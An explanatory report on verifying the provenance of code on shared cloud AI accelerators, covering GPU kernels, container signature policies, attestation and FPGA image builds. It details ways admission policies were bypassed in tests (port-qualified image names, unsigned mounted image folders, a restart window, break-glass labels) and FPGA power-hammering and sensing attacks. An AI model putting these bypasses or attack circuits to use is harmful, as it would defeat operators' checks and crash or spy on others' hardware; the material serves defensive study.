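# Verifying the provenance of applications that run on shared AI accelerators in cloud data centres

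## What runs on a shared accelerator and what provenance means

Cloud providers own and run data centres and rent out the accelerators in them. Accelerators are chips built for the parallel arithmetic of AI, such as graphics processing units (GPUs), tensor processing units (TPUs) and suitably configured field-programmable gate arrays (FPGAs). A provider's customers, called tenants, run their programs on the same hardware, either at the same time or one after another. Most of the code in those programs comes from vendors (chip makers, library authors, model developers and marketplace sellers) rather than from the provider or the tenants. Vendors supply much of it as machine code without the source.

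Provenance means verifiable information about who produced a piece of code, from what source and by what build process. Software distributors have long signed programs for ordinary computers, but accelerators add two complications. Some of the code that the chip executes is generated while the program runs, so nobody can sign it beforehand. The machine's owner, the code's author and the person whose data is at stake are also often three different parties with no particular reason to trust one another.

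Cesarano and Monperrus (2026), in *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems*, assembled a reference stack of 48 open-source projects that organisations use in production AI. The projects declare 4,664 direct dependencies, which pull in 11,508 packages, and the full stack contains about 392 million lines of code. It covers data preparation and training as well as serving, so any one rented GPU runs only part of it.

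### One matrix multiplication, from Python to the chip

NVIDIA documents its GPUs in enough detail to trace a single operation down to the hardware. Suppose a tenant uses PyTorch, an open-source framework for building and running AI models, and writes `a @ b` to multiply two matrices. Matrix multiplications take up most of the GPU's cycles in a typical language model, according to PyTorch's *Generating State-of-the-Art GEMMs with TorchInductor’s CuteDSL backend*.

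By default, PyTorch passes the matrices to cuBLAS, NVIDIA's closed-source linear algebra library (*torch.backends*, 2020). cuBLAS contains many GPU kernels, which are compiled functions that run on the accelerator and are unrelated to operating system kernels. (On neural processing units, another family of accelerators, they are usually called operator binaries.) In a PyTorch forum thread, *Performance Issue*, a developer profiled an application on an A100 GPU and found that it used kernels built for that chip's generation only about 35% of the time. The rest of the time it used kernels built for an older generation. The answer in the thread was that cuBLAS selects kernels using its own heuristics and PyTorch does not control the choice.

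A tenant who wants more speed can wrap the same line in `torch.compile`. PyTorch's compiler, TorchInductor, then checks which of several kernel suppliers ("backends") can handle matrices of this shape and number format, generates candidate kernels from each, times them on the GPU and keeps the fastest. Some candidates come from templates that the PyTorch project maintains in Triton, a language for writing kernels, and others come from NVIDIA. The newest backend queries a Python library that NVIDIA maintains, which can return hundreds of configurations for one multiplication. An NVIDIA performance model narrows these to five by default before the timing starts. According to PyTorch, kernels that NVIDIA adds to this library become available without any change to TorchInductor.

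Timing measurements on the rented machine determine whose code multiplies the matrices. Two tenants with identical source code and packages can run different kernels, and neither could have predicted which one would be selected.

NVIDIA's *The CUDA platform* describes how the code changes form again below the library. A compiler turns C++ into PTX, an assembly language for a virtual GPU, and then turns the PTX into a cubin, which is machine code for one GPU generation. A library file bundles ordinary CPU code with a container called a fatbin, which can hold cubins for several GPUs as well as PTX. If no cubin fits the GPU, the driver compiles the PTX into machine code while the program runs, which is called just-in-time (JIT) compilation. The driver caches the result and discards it at the next driver upgrade. NVIDIA's compiler produces this cached code from the vendor's PTX, so the code was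 never in the package that the vendor shipped.

On GPUs from the Blackwell generation onwards, the driver can modify even a finished cubin built for one chip so that it runs on a related chip. By default, it modifies each kernel separately, when that kernel is launched.

The tenant normally ships the framework, the libraries and its own script as a container image, a bundle of files that a host can start as one isolated program. Many images build on base images from NVIDIA's registry. Cesarano and Monperrus call such images opaque because one image can build on a chain of several upstream images and install packages from several ecosystems, and no single manifest lists everything in the image.

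The image deliberately omits the driver's user-level libraries, which the application needs to run. NVIDIA's *Advanced Usage* gives the reason: these libraries must exactly match the version of the driver module in the host's operating system, so an image that included them would fail on any host with a different driver version. NVIDIA's toolkit instead adds GPU support from the host, and according to NVIDIA's *Architecture Overview* it does so after the container is created but before it starts. A tenant who checks the image's hash therefore does not verify the driver libraries that its process will load.

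NVIDIA compares the driver to an operating system for the GPU, and every use of the chip passes through it. Firmware runs beneath the driver, on small control processors inside the GPU. One of these, the GPU System Processor, takes over initialisation and management work from the driver, and its firmware files ship with the driver, according to NVIDIA's *GSP Firmware*. The most trusted class of firmware carries a signature that the hardware verifies at boot, according to the Linux kernel documentation's *Falcon (FAst Logic Controller)*. The same documentation's *FSP (Foundation Security Processor) and Secure Boot* describes a separate security processor on the Hopper and Blackwell generations, which starts at power-on and finishes its own secure boot before the driver loads.

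| Layer | Usual supplier | Who puts it on the machine | When its bytes are final |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model code (`a @ b`) | Tenant or model developer | Tenant | When the tenant builds the image |
| Framework (PyTorch) | Open-source project | Tenant, in the image | At release |
| Library (cuBLAS) | Chip maker | Tenant, in the image | At release |
| GPU kernel | Chip maker, framework or third party | Library or compiler | At release, or only during the run |
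| Base image | Chip maker's or public registry | Tenant | When the publisher builds it |
| Driver | Chip maker | Provider, or a tenant with its own virtual machine | At release |
| Firmware | Chip maker | Arrives with the driver, or is on the device at power-on | At release |

### How tenants share the hardware

The simplest arrangement is to rent each whole device to one tenant at a time. Kubernetes, the open-source system that many providers use to schedule containers, accepts GPU requests only in whole numbers, so a container gets an entire physical GPU even if it needs only a fraction of one, according to Google Cloud's *About GPU sharing strategies in GKE*. No other tenant uses the device during the job, so the remaining worry is what the previous tenant left in memory or firmware.

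NVIDIA's Multi-Instance GPU (MIG) divides the chip in hardware. NVIDIA (2025) describes up to seven instances per GPU, each with its own ports on the on-chip network, cache banks, memory controllers and address buses. An A100 with 40 GB of memory divides into eight memory slices of 5 GB and seven processor slices. An instance can be split again into "compute instances", which share the parent's memory, so two tenants in compute instances of the same parent are much less isolated from each other than the name MIG suggests.

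Time-slicing needs no special hardware. The GPU switches rapidly between processes and gives each a share of time. Vendors describe its isolation differently. NVIDIA's *Time-Slicing GPUs in Kubernetes* states that there is no memory or fault isolation between the sharers, and AWS's *Use time-slicing with NVIDIA GPUs on Amazon EKS* states that there is no memory or compute isolation. Google Cloud claims that the same mechanism isolates address spaces, performance and errors in software, but says that nothing enforces a limit on how much memory each job takes. Each process probably has its own address space, maintained by the driver, and NVIDIA is probably comparing this with the physical partitions of MIG. If so, the separation depends on the driver working correctly. A related feature, the Multi-Process Service, lets up to 48 processes run on a GPU at once, with shared caches and no isolation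 of errors. NVIDIA designed it for processes that cooperate.

In a managed service, the customer sends a prompt or a dataset to an interface and receives a result, without access to the underlying machine. The provider picks the model file, the kernels, the driver and the chip, and the customer has no file to hash. Cesarano and Monperrus point out that the provider can replace the model without notice, and that the customer can roll back its own components but not the model.

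### Hashes, signatures and attestation

Suppose a library author compiles the matrix-multiplication kernel ahead of time into a file, and a tenant wants to know what the file contains.

A cryptographic hash is a short number computed from a file. Changing one instruction in a kernel changes its hash completely, and nobody has a practical way to construct a different file with the same hash. A signature shows that the holder of a certain private key approved exactly these bytes, and anyone with the matching public key can check it. When there are many files, the publisher lists all their hashes in a manifest and signs the list. The verifier recomputes each hash from the files on its own disk. *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), from the Coalition for Secure AI, an industry group under the standards body OASIS, recommends this for models. It also suggests checking the files both after download and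 just before loading, since they could change in between.

A certificate links a public key, which is only a number, to a named library author. It is a statement that the key belongs to that author, signed by an authority the tenant already trusts. Anyone who steals the private key can sign anything with it, so newer schemes such as Sigstore issue certificates that expire soon after use.

Build provenance is a signed statement that a named build system produced the kernel from a particular version of the source with a particular compiler. The tenant still has to trust the signer unless the build is reproducible, meaning that the same source and build environment always yield identical bytes. An outsider can then detect tampering by recompiling the kernel and comparing hashes. Kernels compiled ahead of time can be reproducible, but trained model weights cannot, because GPU scheduling and rounding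 make every training run come out slightly different. As Cesarano and Monperrus put it, a checkpoint's hash authenticates the file but provides no information about the process that made it.

A transparency log is a public record of releases that anyone can add to and nobody can delete from unnoticed. If the tenant's software refuses any kernel whose hash is not in the log, the library author cannot secretly send one customer a special version, because that version's hash would have to be public. The log does not stop the author from publishing such a version, so someone has to check the entries to detect it.

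An allow-list uses these checks to decide which code may run. It names the accepted signers or hashes, and the machine refuses everything else. The Coalition for Secure AI leaves that policy to the party consuming the code, which can also add rules that no signature covers, such as a ban on a risky file format. A list of hashes works well enough for cuBLAS but poorly for a JIT-compiled kernel, whose bytes do not exist when the list is written. The practical alternative is to list the PTX and the compiler and trust the kernel they produce.

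All of this happens before the code runs, on a machine that the tenant may not control. A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a hardware-isolated region whose code and data the host's owner cannot read or alter. According to RAND's *Confidential Computing, Secure Enclaves, and Attestation*, the processor encrypts the region's memory and decrypts it only for computation, which is meant to protect the region even if the host's operating system is compromised. A confidential virtual machine (confidential VM) is a virtual machine that runs entirely inside a TEE on the CPU.

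The tenant asks for an attestation to find out what is in the region. The hardware or trusted firmware hashes the code and configuration at start-up (each hash is called a measurement), and a key rooted in the chip signs a report of the measurements. The tenant compares the report with the values it expects, and only then releases the key that decrypts its model. NVIDIA's recent data-centre GPUs can sign such reports about themselves. The word also has looser uses. The Coalition for Secure AI calls any signed claim an attestation, and RAND applies the term mainly to assurances about a model's performance or fairness. Neither use involves a chip.

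The value of an attestation depends on what it measures. If the measurements cover only the virtual machine's boot image, and the driver compiles the multiplication kernel an hour later, the report is still genuine but gives the tenant no direct evidence about that kernel.

### Who checks whom

The same tools serve parties with opposed interests, and it is easy to credit a check with protecting someone it was never meant for.

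A provider wants to protect itself and its other tenants from a tenant's code. A hostile multiplication kernel might try to read a neighbour's memory, crash a shared GPU or attack the driver. The provider can demand a signature or scan the code as an admission check, a test that a job must pass before the scheduler starts it. Alternatively, it can skip inspection and rely on partitions to contain the code.

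A tenant may also want protection from the provider. The provider's staff, or an intruder with their privileges, can choose the driver and alter the libraries that the host adds to the container. The tenant can check the provider's machine through attestation and use a TEE to limit what the host can see. This conflicts with the provider's aim of checking the tenant's code, because a TEE that hides the tenant's kernel from the provider also hides it from the provider's scanner.

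The owner of a valuable model has a third worry, about the kernels that the model calls. The model's weights and a vendor's multiplication kernel are in the same process, and NVIDIA notes that work submitted within one process shares an address space, with no memory protection between pieces of work. A kernel that receives pointers to `a` and `b` can try other addresses too. The CPU half of the kernel's library runs with all the rights of the process, usually including network access. The model owner has to check the kernel's vendor or the kernel itself. Neither MIG nor a TEE helps much, because both isolate the process as a whole and the suspect code runs inside it.

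### Four questions to ask of any check

For each mechanism, the evidence can answer up to four separate questions about a piece of code:

1. Who signed it?
2. Is it unchanged since then?
3. Is it what is running now?
4. Is it harmless?

Signatures and certificates show who signed the code, and hashes show whether its bytes have changed. Attestation can show what is running, but only the parts it measures. None of these tools examines what the code does.

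A library can pass signature, hash and attestation checks and still leak a model's weights. For example, its matrix multiplication kernel might return correct results on every test but, when one matrix has an unusual width, also copy a block of the weights into a spare buffer. The CPU half of the library then sends the buffer to an outside address. The signature would be valid because the vendor signed the library, and the hash would match because nobody altered it in transit. An attestation that covers the kernel would confirm that the GPU is executing exactly this code.

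This can happen without the vendor intending it. An attacker inside the vendor's build system can insert the copying step before the file is signed, and Cesarano and Monperrus note that the signatures are still valid because the legitimate system produced the file. They cite LiteLLM, a widely used AI library, as a case from early 2026. A reproducible build would expose this insertion, because an outsider compiling the published source would get different bytes, but it would not expose the same lines if they had been added to the source itself. An accidental bug, such as a write past the end of a matrix, also passes all these checks.

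The Coalition for Secure AI acknowledges that signing does not guarantee that a model performs well or robustly, though a consumer who catches a signer in a false claim can trust that signer less afterwards. This gives vendors a reason to be careful, but it does not protect the first customer to run a bad kernel.

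## What cloud providers check before a job starts

Google checks its own software more strictly than its customers' software. A Google service that handles user data normally starts only if the company can trace it to reviewed source code and a known build. By default, Google's public cloud runs a tenant's container without requiring a signature. AWS and Microsoft also leave it to tenants to require signatures. This is probably partly because a provider knows how its own code was produced but usually has no right to inspect a tenant's.

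### Google's own services

Google runs its services on Borg, its internal equivalent of Kubernetes. *How Google Does It* (Lees and Chuvakin, 2025) reports that the company launches more than 4 billion containers a week. According to Google Cloud's *Binary Authorization for Borg*, last updated in May 2024, Google checks Borg jobs mainly to guard against insiders, meaning an employee acting alone or an attacker who has stolen an employee's credentials.

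An engineer who wants to change a service submits the change to a central source repository, where at least one other engineer must approve it. An isolated build system compiles the code and signs a record of the sources, the dependencies, the build settings and the hashes of the resulting files. The program then goes into a container image. When someone asks Borg to run the image, Borg's central controller compares the job with a policy for that service. The default policy has three requirements:

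- The image must trace back to human-readable source, which Google keeps for at least 18 months.
- The source must come from a defined place in the repository.
- Command-line flags and other settings must have gone through the same review as the code.

The controller also issues the cryptographic credentials that a job uses to identify itself to other services, but only after the job passes. An unapproved program therefore gets neither a machine nor access to user data, even if the engineer who launched it has permission to deploy. Another process re-checks running jobs at least once a day, because policies change and some jobs start under an emergency override. If a job fails, the process alerts the service's owners, who have to fix the problem.

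Google admits that it often lacks the same review controls for changes that outside developers make to third-party code. It checks that an import is appropriate, for example that it is the latest version, but a vendor's library can probably be approved for import even if no one at Google has read every line. Iterative development of machine-learning code is another exception. Google finds human review before each deployment a poor fit there and uses alternative controls, which it does not describe.

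The check applies to jobs, and Google's description of it does not cover the GPU driver or the firmware underneath. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024), an analysis of how providers could support AI regulation, lists firmware patches among a provider's usual duties. Patching firmware is different from verifying who signed it, so the list is not evidence of a signature check.

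### What tenants can require

Google Cloud sells a related service called Binary Authorization. It covers Google's managed Kubernetes service, its Cloud Run service for running containers without managing servers, and two other container platforms. It does not cover plain virtual machines, so it does not check a program that a tenant starts by hand on a rented GPU machine.

The tenant writes one policy for each project. Google Cloud's *Key concepts* explains that a rule can allow every image, refuse every image, or require a signed approval. Google calls this approval an attestation, although it involves no hardware measurement. A person or an automated build step signs the image's hash with a private key, and the tenant registers the matching public key with Google. The tenant decides what the signature means, for example that a particular build system produced the image or that a tester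 passed it.

Tenants have to turn on Binary Authorization when they set up a cluster, and its default policy allows all images, according to Google Cloud's *Configure a Binary Authorization policy with GKE*. The policy's enforcement mode is "block and log", but because its rule accepts everything, a cluster can enforce the policy without blocking any images. The security company Trend Micro therefore tells auditors to check both settings.

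Images can also skip the policy because of where they are stored. Google exempts certain paths that hold system images, since clusters could not start without them, and tenants can add their own exemptions. Exempting a whole directory lets anyone who can upload to it bypass the policy, which tenants can avoid by exempting only a specific image, identified by its hash.

On AWS, the image registry can automatically sign every image when a customer uploads it, according to AWS's *Streamline container image signatures with Amazon ECR managed signing*. Checking the signature is a separate step, which AWS describes as automatic only once the customer has configured it. According to AWS's *Validate container image signatures during deployment*, customers of its Kubernetes service can choose among open-source tools for this, and customers of its other container service can attach a small verification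 program to their deployments. A signature added on upload probably shows little more than that an authorised account uploaded the image.

Microsoft warns customers not to use Image Integrity, its managed check for Azure's Kubernetes service, in production. It can record unsigned images but cannot block them. Microsoft says customers who want to block them can install Ratify, an open-source verifier, and set the policy's effect to "deny".

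On all three clouds, the tenant decides whether to check image signatures and which signers to trust. This protects tenants from problems in their own build pipelines and from colleagues who might deploy something unapproved. It gives very little protection to other tenants on a shared GPU, because a hostile tenant can sign a malicious image with its own key or leave the check off.

### One GPU job, from digest to decision

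NVIDIA's *Supply Chain Verification* includes test results for policies of this kind. NVIDIA tested the policies on local Kubernetes clusters, not in a production cloud, and used the open-source policy engine Kyverno to apply them.

Suppose a company keeps approved software in a private registry and wants its GPU cluster to run nothing else. An engineer looks up a software image's hash, called its digest, and signs it with the company's private key. The engineer signs the digest rather than a tag such as `v26.7.2` because whoever controls the registry can move a tag to a different image. The signing tool then stores the signature next to the image. An attacker can't reuse the signature for another image because it contains the original digest.

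A colleague then submits a job that requests one GPU and refers to the image by its tag. Before Kubernetes looks for a free GPU, it sends the request to Kyverno, which does the following:

1. It looks up the digest that the tag currently points to.
2. It fetches the image's signatures from the registry.
3. It checks them against the public key in the company's policy.
4. If one is valid, it adds the digest to the image reference and approves the job.

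The machine with the GPU later downloads exactly the image that Kyverno checked, even if someone has moved the tag in the meantime.

If the signature is missing, Kubernetes rejects the request and no container starts. The user sees a message that the image lacks the company's signature. Kyverno logs an unsigned image differently from one signed with a different key, and AWS also has separate error messages for the two cases. Google's service blocks the deployment and writes the reason to an audit log.

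The images rejected in NVIDIA's tests included its own CUDA 13 image, which lacked the site's signature, the only one the policy accepted. This kind of policy blocks images the site has not approved, even those from well-known vendors.

NVIDIA also found several ways to bypass the checks. One set of policies covered only images with particular names, so it blocked an old image at `ghcr.io/nvidia/aicr` but admitted the same image unchecked when the address included a port number (`ghcr.io:443/nvidia/aicr`). A policy that matches every name prevents this.

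Another gap is a bigger problem for AI jobs because it can let in unsigned libraries or model weights. Since version 1.35, Kubernetes by default lets a job mount an image as a folder of files instead of running it. A job with a signed container and an unsigned mounted folder passed the check. NVIDIA's remedy is an extra policy that bans all such folders.

Kyverno can also be unavailable. When NVIDIA shut it down and restarted it, the new copy took about 16 seconds to resume checking. An unsigned image got in during that time, while the policy's status still showed that the check was configured. If the registry is unreachable, Kyverno instead refuses every job the policy covers, including one whose image it verified minutes earlier. After such an outage, an operations team has good reason to want an override.

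Even a policy without these gaps would cover only what is in the image. It would not check the driver libraries that the host adds.

### NVIDIA's records for its cluster software

The company in this example vouches for every image itself. NVIDIA publishes evidence that lets customers directly check the origin of its AI Cluster Runtime (AICR) images. AICR is open-source software that generates tested configurations for GPU clusters, and each of its seven container images comes with three signed documents.

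The first record gives the image's build provenance, down to the automated run that produced it. The second lists the image's components, such as libraries and their versions. The third lists the known vulnerabilities that NVIDIA has examined and judged irrelevant to the image. For most images this third list is empty, which means only that NVIDIA has not dismissed any vulnerability. NVIDIA warns customers not to take an empty list as a sign that the image has no vulnerabilities.

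The provenance for AICR's images meets Build Level 3 of SLSA, an open specification that includes key concepts from Google's internal check. At Level 2, the build service signs the provenance, so it does not rely only on the developers' word. Level 3 also requires isolation, so the provenance comes from a dedicated workflow that the project's ordinary release script cannot tamper with. AICR's command-line program remains at Level 2.

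Even with all this in place, it is easy to misidentify who signed an image. The signing certificate names NVIDIA's workflow, a script on GitHub, even when another project calls it. Any GitHub project can call the script, so a policy that checks only this name would also accept provenance from a stranger's project. The certificate lists the calling project in a separate field, and Kyverno's newer policies can require that it be NVIDIA's. Kyverno's older policies and Policy Controller, an alternative from the Sigstore project, cannot require this.

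The component list is harder to enforce than the provenance. A tag normally points to an index, which lists the versions of an image for different processors. NVIDIA attaches a component list to each version, because the contents differ, but not to the index. In NVIDIA's tests, a policy that required provenance admitted the image, but one that required the component list rejected it even though the list existed. Kyverno also rejected a 5.5 MB list because of its size, until NVIDIA raised the default limit of 2 MiB.

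These documents cover only AICR's own images. A configuration from AICR also installs other components, such as the GPU Operator, which is NVIDIA's software for managing GPUs on Kubernetes. A policy that requires AICR's provenance does not check these other components.

AICR packages each configuration as a bundle of files that installs the cluster software. NVIDIA's *Artifact Verification* defines four trust levels for bundles:

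| Level | What the check found |
|---|---|
| Verified | Every file matches the checksum list and there are no extra files. The signatures on the bundle and on the AICR program that made it are valid, and no outside data went in. |
| Attested | The files and the bundle's signature are valid, but the program's signature is missing or the bundle includes outside data. |
| Unverified | The files match the list, but nobody signed the bundle. |
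| Unknown | The list is missing, incomplete or invalid, or a signature fails. |

AICR signs a bundle only if the bundle's creator requests it. The default check requires each bundle to meet only the highest level it could reach, so a deliberately unsigned bundle passes. A customer who wants to verify the full chain back to NVIDIA has to explicitly require the "verified" level.

### An inventory of what is running

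A signed bundle has no information about the jobs that application teams later run on the cluster. Those teams update their software independently, and two machines can run different code under the same image tag if one downloaded the image later. NVIDIA's *Validating GPU Platforms with Runtime AI Inventory* (2026) gives this as the reason the company added an inventory tool to AICR in November 2026. Google created the tool, k8s-aibom, and released it in July 2026. Before adopting it, NVIDIA checked the tool's provenance against the build identity it expected from Google and pinned the image to an exact digest.

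The tool searches the image names, environment variables and command-line arguments of running jobs for signs of AI software. *Securing the AI supply chain on GKE* (Messenger, 2026) gives the example of an image name that begins with `vllm/`, from which the tool infers that the job uses vLLM, a program for serving language models. The tool labels a finding "declared" if it appears explicitly in the job's configuration, "inferred" if it comes from pattern matching, and "unresolved" if AI software seems to be present but the tool cannot determine which model is running.

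If the configuration contains `--model meta-llama/Llama-2-7b`, the tool can record that model name, but the name does not prove which weights the job loaded. Messenger presents the records as audit-grade evidence, partly because Google's storage can prevent them from being overwritten. This protects a record after the tool has written it, but if a tenant disguises an image's name and arguments, the tool will probably miss the job or permanently store a wrong description.

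The tool's coverage is also narrow so far. Two of AICR's ready-made configurations include it by default, and both are for serving models on H100 GPUs in Google's Kubernetes service. Users can add it to AICR's other configurations for that service. Within a cluster, the tool writes records only for sections that have opted in, and NVIDIA notes that it recognises only certain kinds of job. It reports what it finds but does not block anything.

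### Compiled programs on GPUs, TPUs and Trainium

Image policies cover a compiled program only indirectly. If a GPU kernel is already in the image, the image's digest covers its bytes, but the signature comes from whoever approved the image, who may not know who wrote the kernel. Neither the digest nor the signature covers a kernel that is JIT-compiled while the job runs.

The same limit applies to Google's TPUs and to Trainium, AWS's own AI chip, whenever a compiler produces the program after the admission check. FPGA cloud providers can verify more, because they may build and sign the customer's design themselves.

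The documentation for these image checks does not establish whether the software that loads a compiled program onto a GPU, TPU or Trainium chip checks the program's author. The two checks are independent, so a tenant can enforce a strict image policy on a machine whose loader accepts any program. Neither Binary Authorization nor AWS's image signing is therefore evidence that a rented accelerator verifies who compiled its programs.

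### What a provider can verify without reading the code

In 2024, Heim and colleagues considered which facts about a tenant a provider could verify for a regulator, drawing partly on six interviews with commercial providers. They thought identity checks were likely feasible for the few customers who rent enough hardware to train the most advanced models. They suggested that providers adopt the more thorough checks banks use for high-risk clients, because a determined customer can fake names and addresses.

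Compute use is easier to check. The provider knows how many chips the tenant rented and for how long, and multiplying these by the chips' peak speed gives an upper limit on the operations performed. A tenant who rents 1,000 chips, each capable of 10<sup>15</sup> operations per second, for 30 days cannot have used more than about 2.6 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations, whatever code they ran. The tenant can hardly falsify the chip count or rental time, since the bill depends on them.

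Providers can often guess the type of job as well. Training a large model keeps thousands of chips busy at a fairly constant rate and produces characteristic traffic between them. Heim and colleagues cite classifiers that reached 95% accuracy across ten model architectures, using a dataset of more than 3,000 accelerator jobs, but doubt that this would carry over to real data centres. Researchers had mostly run the labelled jobs themselves, under more uniform conditions than a provider would see. An error rate of 5% could also be too high if each false alarm went to a regulator. A tenant could also disguise a job, though this would probably slow it down.

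They judged that a provider could not verify the code itself, the training data or the particular model without seeing confidential material. Providers promise not to look at this material unless they must to keep the cluster healthy or the law compels them.

Image digests solve part of this problem. A provider can recognise an approved image by its hash without reading the contents, but someone the provider trusts must have inspected the image first. This is plausible for a public release of PyTorch but much less so for a company's private training code.

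Google's inventory tool, released two years after the analysis by Heim and colleagues, can report which model a job is declared to run. The tool relies on the tenant's own configuration, and the tenant's staff control where the records go, so it does not provide the verification that Heim and colleagues thought was out of reach. They hoped that a trusted execution environment (TEE) would let a tenant prove one fact about a job and keep everything else hidden, but cautioned that nobody had yet fully validated this in production.

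### Overrides and dry runs

Google documents a way around both of its checks. On the public service, a tenant can start an image that the policy forbids by adding a "break-glass" label to the job's specification, according to Google Cloud's *Use breakglass (GKE, Distributed Cloud)*. Anyone who can submit a job can therefore probably use the label. Google logs every use, even when the image would have passed the check, but the log helps only if someone reads it. Inside Google, an engineer who uses the emergency flag must give a written justification, and the system notifies both the central security team and the service's owners.

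Tenants can also run a policy in "dry run" mode, which logs violations but lets the images start. Google began this way internally. Lees and Chuvakin report that Google's operations staff spent more time fixing problems than preventing them, and that the company now typically turns on blocking for new projects after only a brief trial. NVIDIA calls its bundle check "advisory" when it runs in a deployment pipeline, because anyone with the cluster's credentials can skip the pipeline and install the software directly.

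Neither of Google's accounts of its internal system gives the number of jobs that run under an exception or an override. Such documentation can show how a provider designed a check and what its default settings are. Finding out what share of GPU clusters actually block unsigned images, and how often staff override the block, would require audit logs, which providers and tenants normally keep private.

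## FPGA clouds, where the provider builds and signs the customer's design

FPGA tenants on AWS and Microsoft's Azure submit a nearly finished circuit design, whereas GPU tenants supply finished machine code or a program that generates it. The FPGA provider checks the design and produces the file that programs the chip, mainly to protect its hardware, because a bad design can crash or wear out the machine it runs on.

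### How a circuit design can harm the chip

A GPU program runs on circuits that the manufacturer built, whereas an FPGA program, called a bitstream, configures the circuits themselves. An FPGA is a grid of small logic blocks with programmable wiring between them. The blocks contain look-up tables, tiny memories that can act as any simple logic function, and flip-flops, which each store one bit. The bitstream fills in the tables and sets the switches in the wiring.

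*Denial-of-Service on FPGA-based Cloud Infrastructures* (La, Pham and colleagues, 2021) describes power-hammering, an attack that can use circuits called ring oscillators. To make one, a designer sets a look-up table to output the opposite of its input, then connects the output back to the input. The signal flips between 0 and 1 as fast as the hardware allows, up to about 6 GHz, while normal FPGA designs run at a few hundred megahertz. Every flip uses power. One oscillator is harmless, but a data-centre FPGA has over a million look-up tables, and a design full of oscillators can need more power than the board can supply. This can crash the board and may disturb equipment that shares its power supply.

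An attacker can also use a ring oscillator to spy on other circuits. The oscillator slows down slightly when a nearby circuit draws more power, because the supply voltage drops. By counting the oscillator's flips, the attacker can track the nearby circuit's power use, and the pattern can reveal the data that circuit is processing.

Some bitstreams can create short circuits inside the chip. Each short circuit draws only a few milliamps, but an attacker could create hundreds of thousands of them. La and colleagues could not try this on AWS, because it requires editing the bitstream and AWS generates every bitstream itself.

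### From design to signed image on AWS F2

F2 is AWS's current range of rented FPGA machines. AWS divides each FPGA into a "shell", its own logic for managing the chip and communicating with the host, and an area for the customer's logic. A tenant gets a design onto the chip in six steps:

1. The tenant describes the circuit in code and runs tools from AMD, the chip's maker. The tools produce a design checkpoint, a file that records the circuit's components, their positions on the chip and the wiring between them.
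2. AWS's build scripts put the checkpoint in an archive with a text file called the manifest. AWS specifies that the manifest contains the checkpoint's SHA-256 hash, the versions of the shell and tools, and the date.
3. The tenant uploads the archive and requests an image. As described in AWS's *create-fpga-image*, AWS returns one identifier for managing the image and another for loading it.
4. AWS compares the hash with the checkpoint, checks the design against its rules and generates the bitstream. This can take hours for a large design.
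5. AWS packages the result as an Amazon FPGA Image, which is "compiled, encrypted, and signed" according to AWS's *Amazon FPGA Images (AFIs) Guide*.
6. On an F2 machine, the tenant runs a command with the image's global identifier. The command contacts AWS over a control channel, as AWS's *Amazon FPGA Image (AFI) Management Tools* explains, and AWS's system loads the image. The tenant never handles the bitstream.

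The hash in step 2 detects a damaged upload. It gives little protection against an attacker who can replace the whole archive, because the attacker can write a new hash and the manifest has no field for a signature.

Microsoft has a similar procedure for its NP-series machines. *FPGA attestation for Azure NP-Series VMs (Preview)* uses "attestation" to mean that the service validates the customer's design and returns a bitstream, without measuring the hardware. This takes about 30 minutes for a 300 MB design and took an hour for a 1.6 GB design. Microsoft rejects designs that connect to the card's network ports.

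### What AWS's signature certifies

AWS's guide does not define what the signature on an image certifies. The procedure suggests it certifies that AWS generated the bitstream from a checkpoint that passed its checks, and that nobody has altered the image since. The signature probably does not certify who designed the circuit, because the manifest has no field for an author or source code, and AWS receives the design only after the tenant's tools have compiled it.

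AWS records which account owns each image, which matters most when a tenant runs someone else's design. An owner can let particular accounts load an image, make it public or publish it on AWS Marketplace. According to AWS, someone who looks up a shared image sees its name, its description and the owner's account number. The owner chooses the name and description. The account number identifies who controls the image, but that party may have bought the circuit from another company or included components from several.

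In AWS's examples, the listing also omits the checkpoint's hash, so a buyer who has the source code has no documented way to confirm that the image was built from it.

La and colleagues describe how a seller could exploit this by publishing a popular Bitcoin-mining design with a hidden power-hammering circuit, so that customers who run it crash their own machines. AWS's signature on the image would still be valid. *Secure Aggregate Encryption with Identity-Based Authentication for Multi-Vendor FPGA Cloud Deployment* (2026) proposes one way to authenticate the individual vendors as well.

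### Which designs AWS refuses

AWS documents two kinds of design that it refuses to build. One contains a combinatorial loop, a path through logic that returns to its starting point without passing through a flip-flop, as in a basic ring oscillator. The other uses any of fifteen restricted components, including ones that can reconfigure the chip, access its debugging interface or read its serial number.

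AWS also limits how much power a design can draw while it runs. If an F2 design exceeds the limit, AWS's system turns off the clocks it supplies to the design.

The checks rely heavily on AMD's design tools. The version La and colleagues examined had more than 5,000 rules, meant mainly to catch engineers' mistakes, and only three checked for combinatorial loops. AWS reported violations of timing and power limits but still built the image.

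### Crashing rented machines

La and colleagues found nine malicious designs that passed all of AWS's checks on F1, the predecessor of F2. Several still used loops, but the loops ran through components that AMD's rules did not trace, such as latches or the dedicated wiring for fast addition. Others used glitches, the brief extra flips that occur when signals arrive at a logic gate at slightly different times. *Security of Cloud FPGAs* (2020), a survey, describes slower oscillators that avoid combinatorial loops and draw less power but can still cause faults.

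Power monitoring did not stop the attack. F1 issued a warning at 85 W and stopped the tenant's clocks at about 105 W. The researchers' design generated its own clock with an oscillator, so it kept running, and the machine froze at about 134 W.

In 96 further runs, the team crashed F1 machines with designs that drew 396 W. They waited about an hour on average before they could start another machine, and 22 hours at most. The paper's abstract instead gives 369 W and a longest outage of more than 200 hours. The team estimated that 100 attacks on the smallest machine would cost the attacker $14 and cost AWS $129 in lost rent. AWS had permitted the tests. The paper does not report a fix by AWS, but the team published extra design rules that detect every oscillator they had tried on AWS.

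A design can also do damage without exceeding the power limit. In the 2025 talk *How to render cloud FPGAs useless*, Dirk Koch, one of La's co-authors, described lab tests that concentrated 130 W in less than 1% of an FPGA. The chip survived, but in related tests that stayed within the normal power budget, some wires became up to 70% slower within days. A later tenant's design could then fail because its signals arrive too late.

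### Spying on neighbours and previous tenants

*Are Cloud FPGAs Really Vulnerable to Power Analysis Attacks?* (2020) reports the first recovery of an encryption key from a circuit on a real F1 machine. The attackers measured voltage changes with a loop-free sensor called a delay line, a chain of components that a signal crosses more slowly when the voltage drops. AWS rents each FPGA to only one tenant at a time, so the sensor and the encryption circuit were probably in the same test design.

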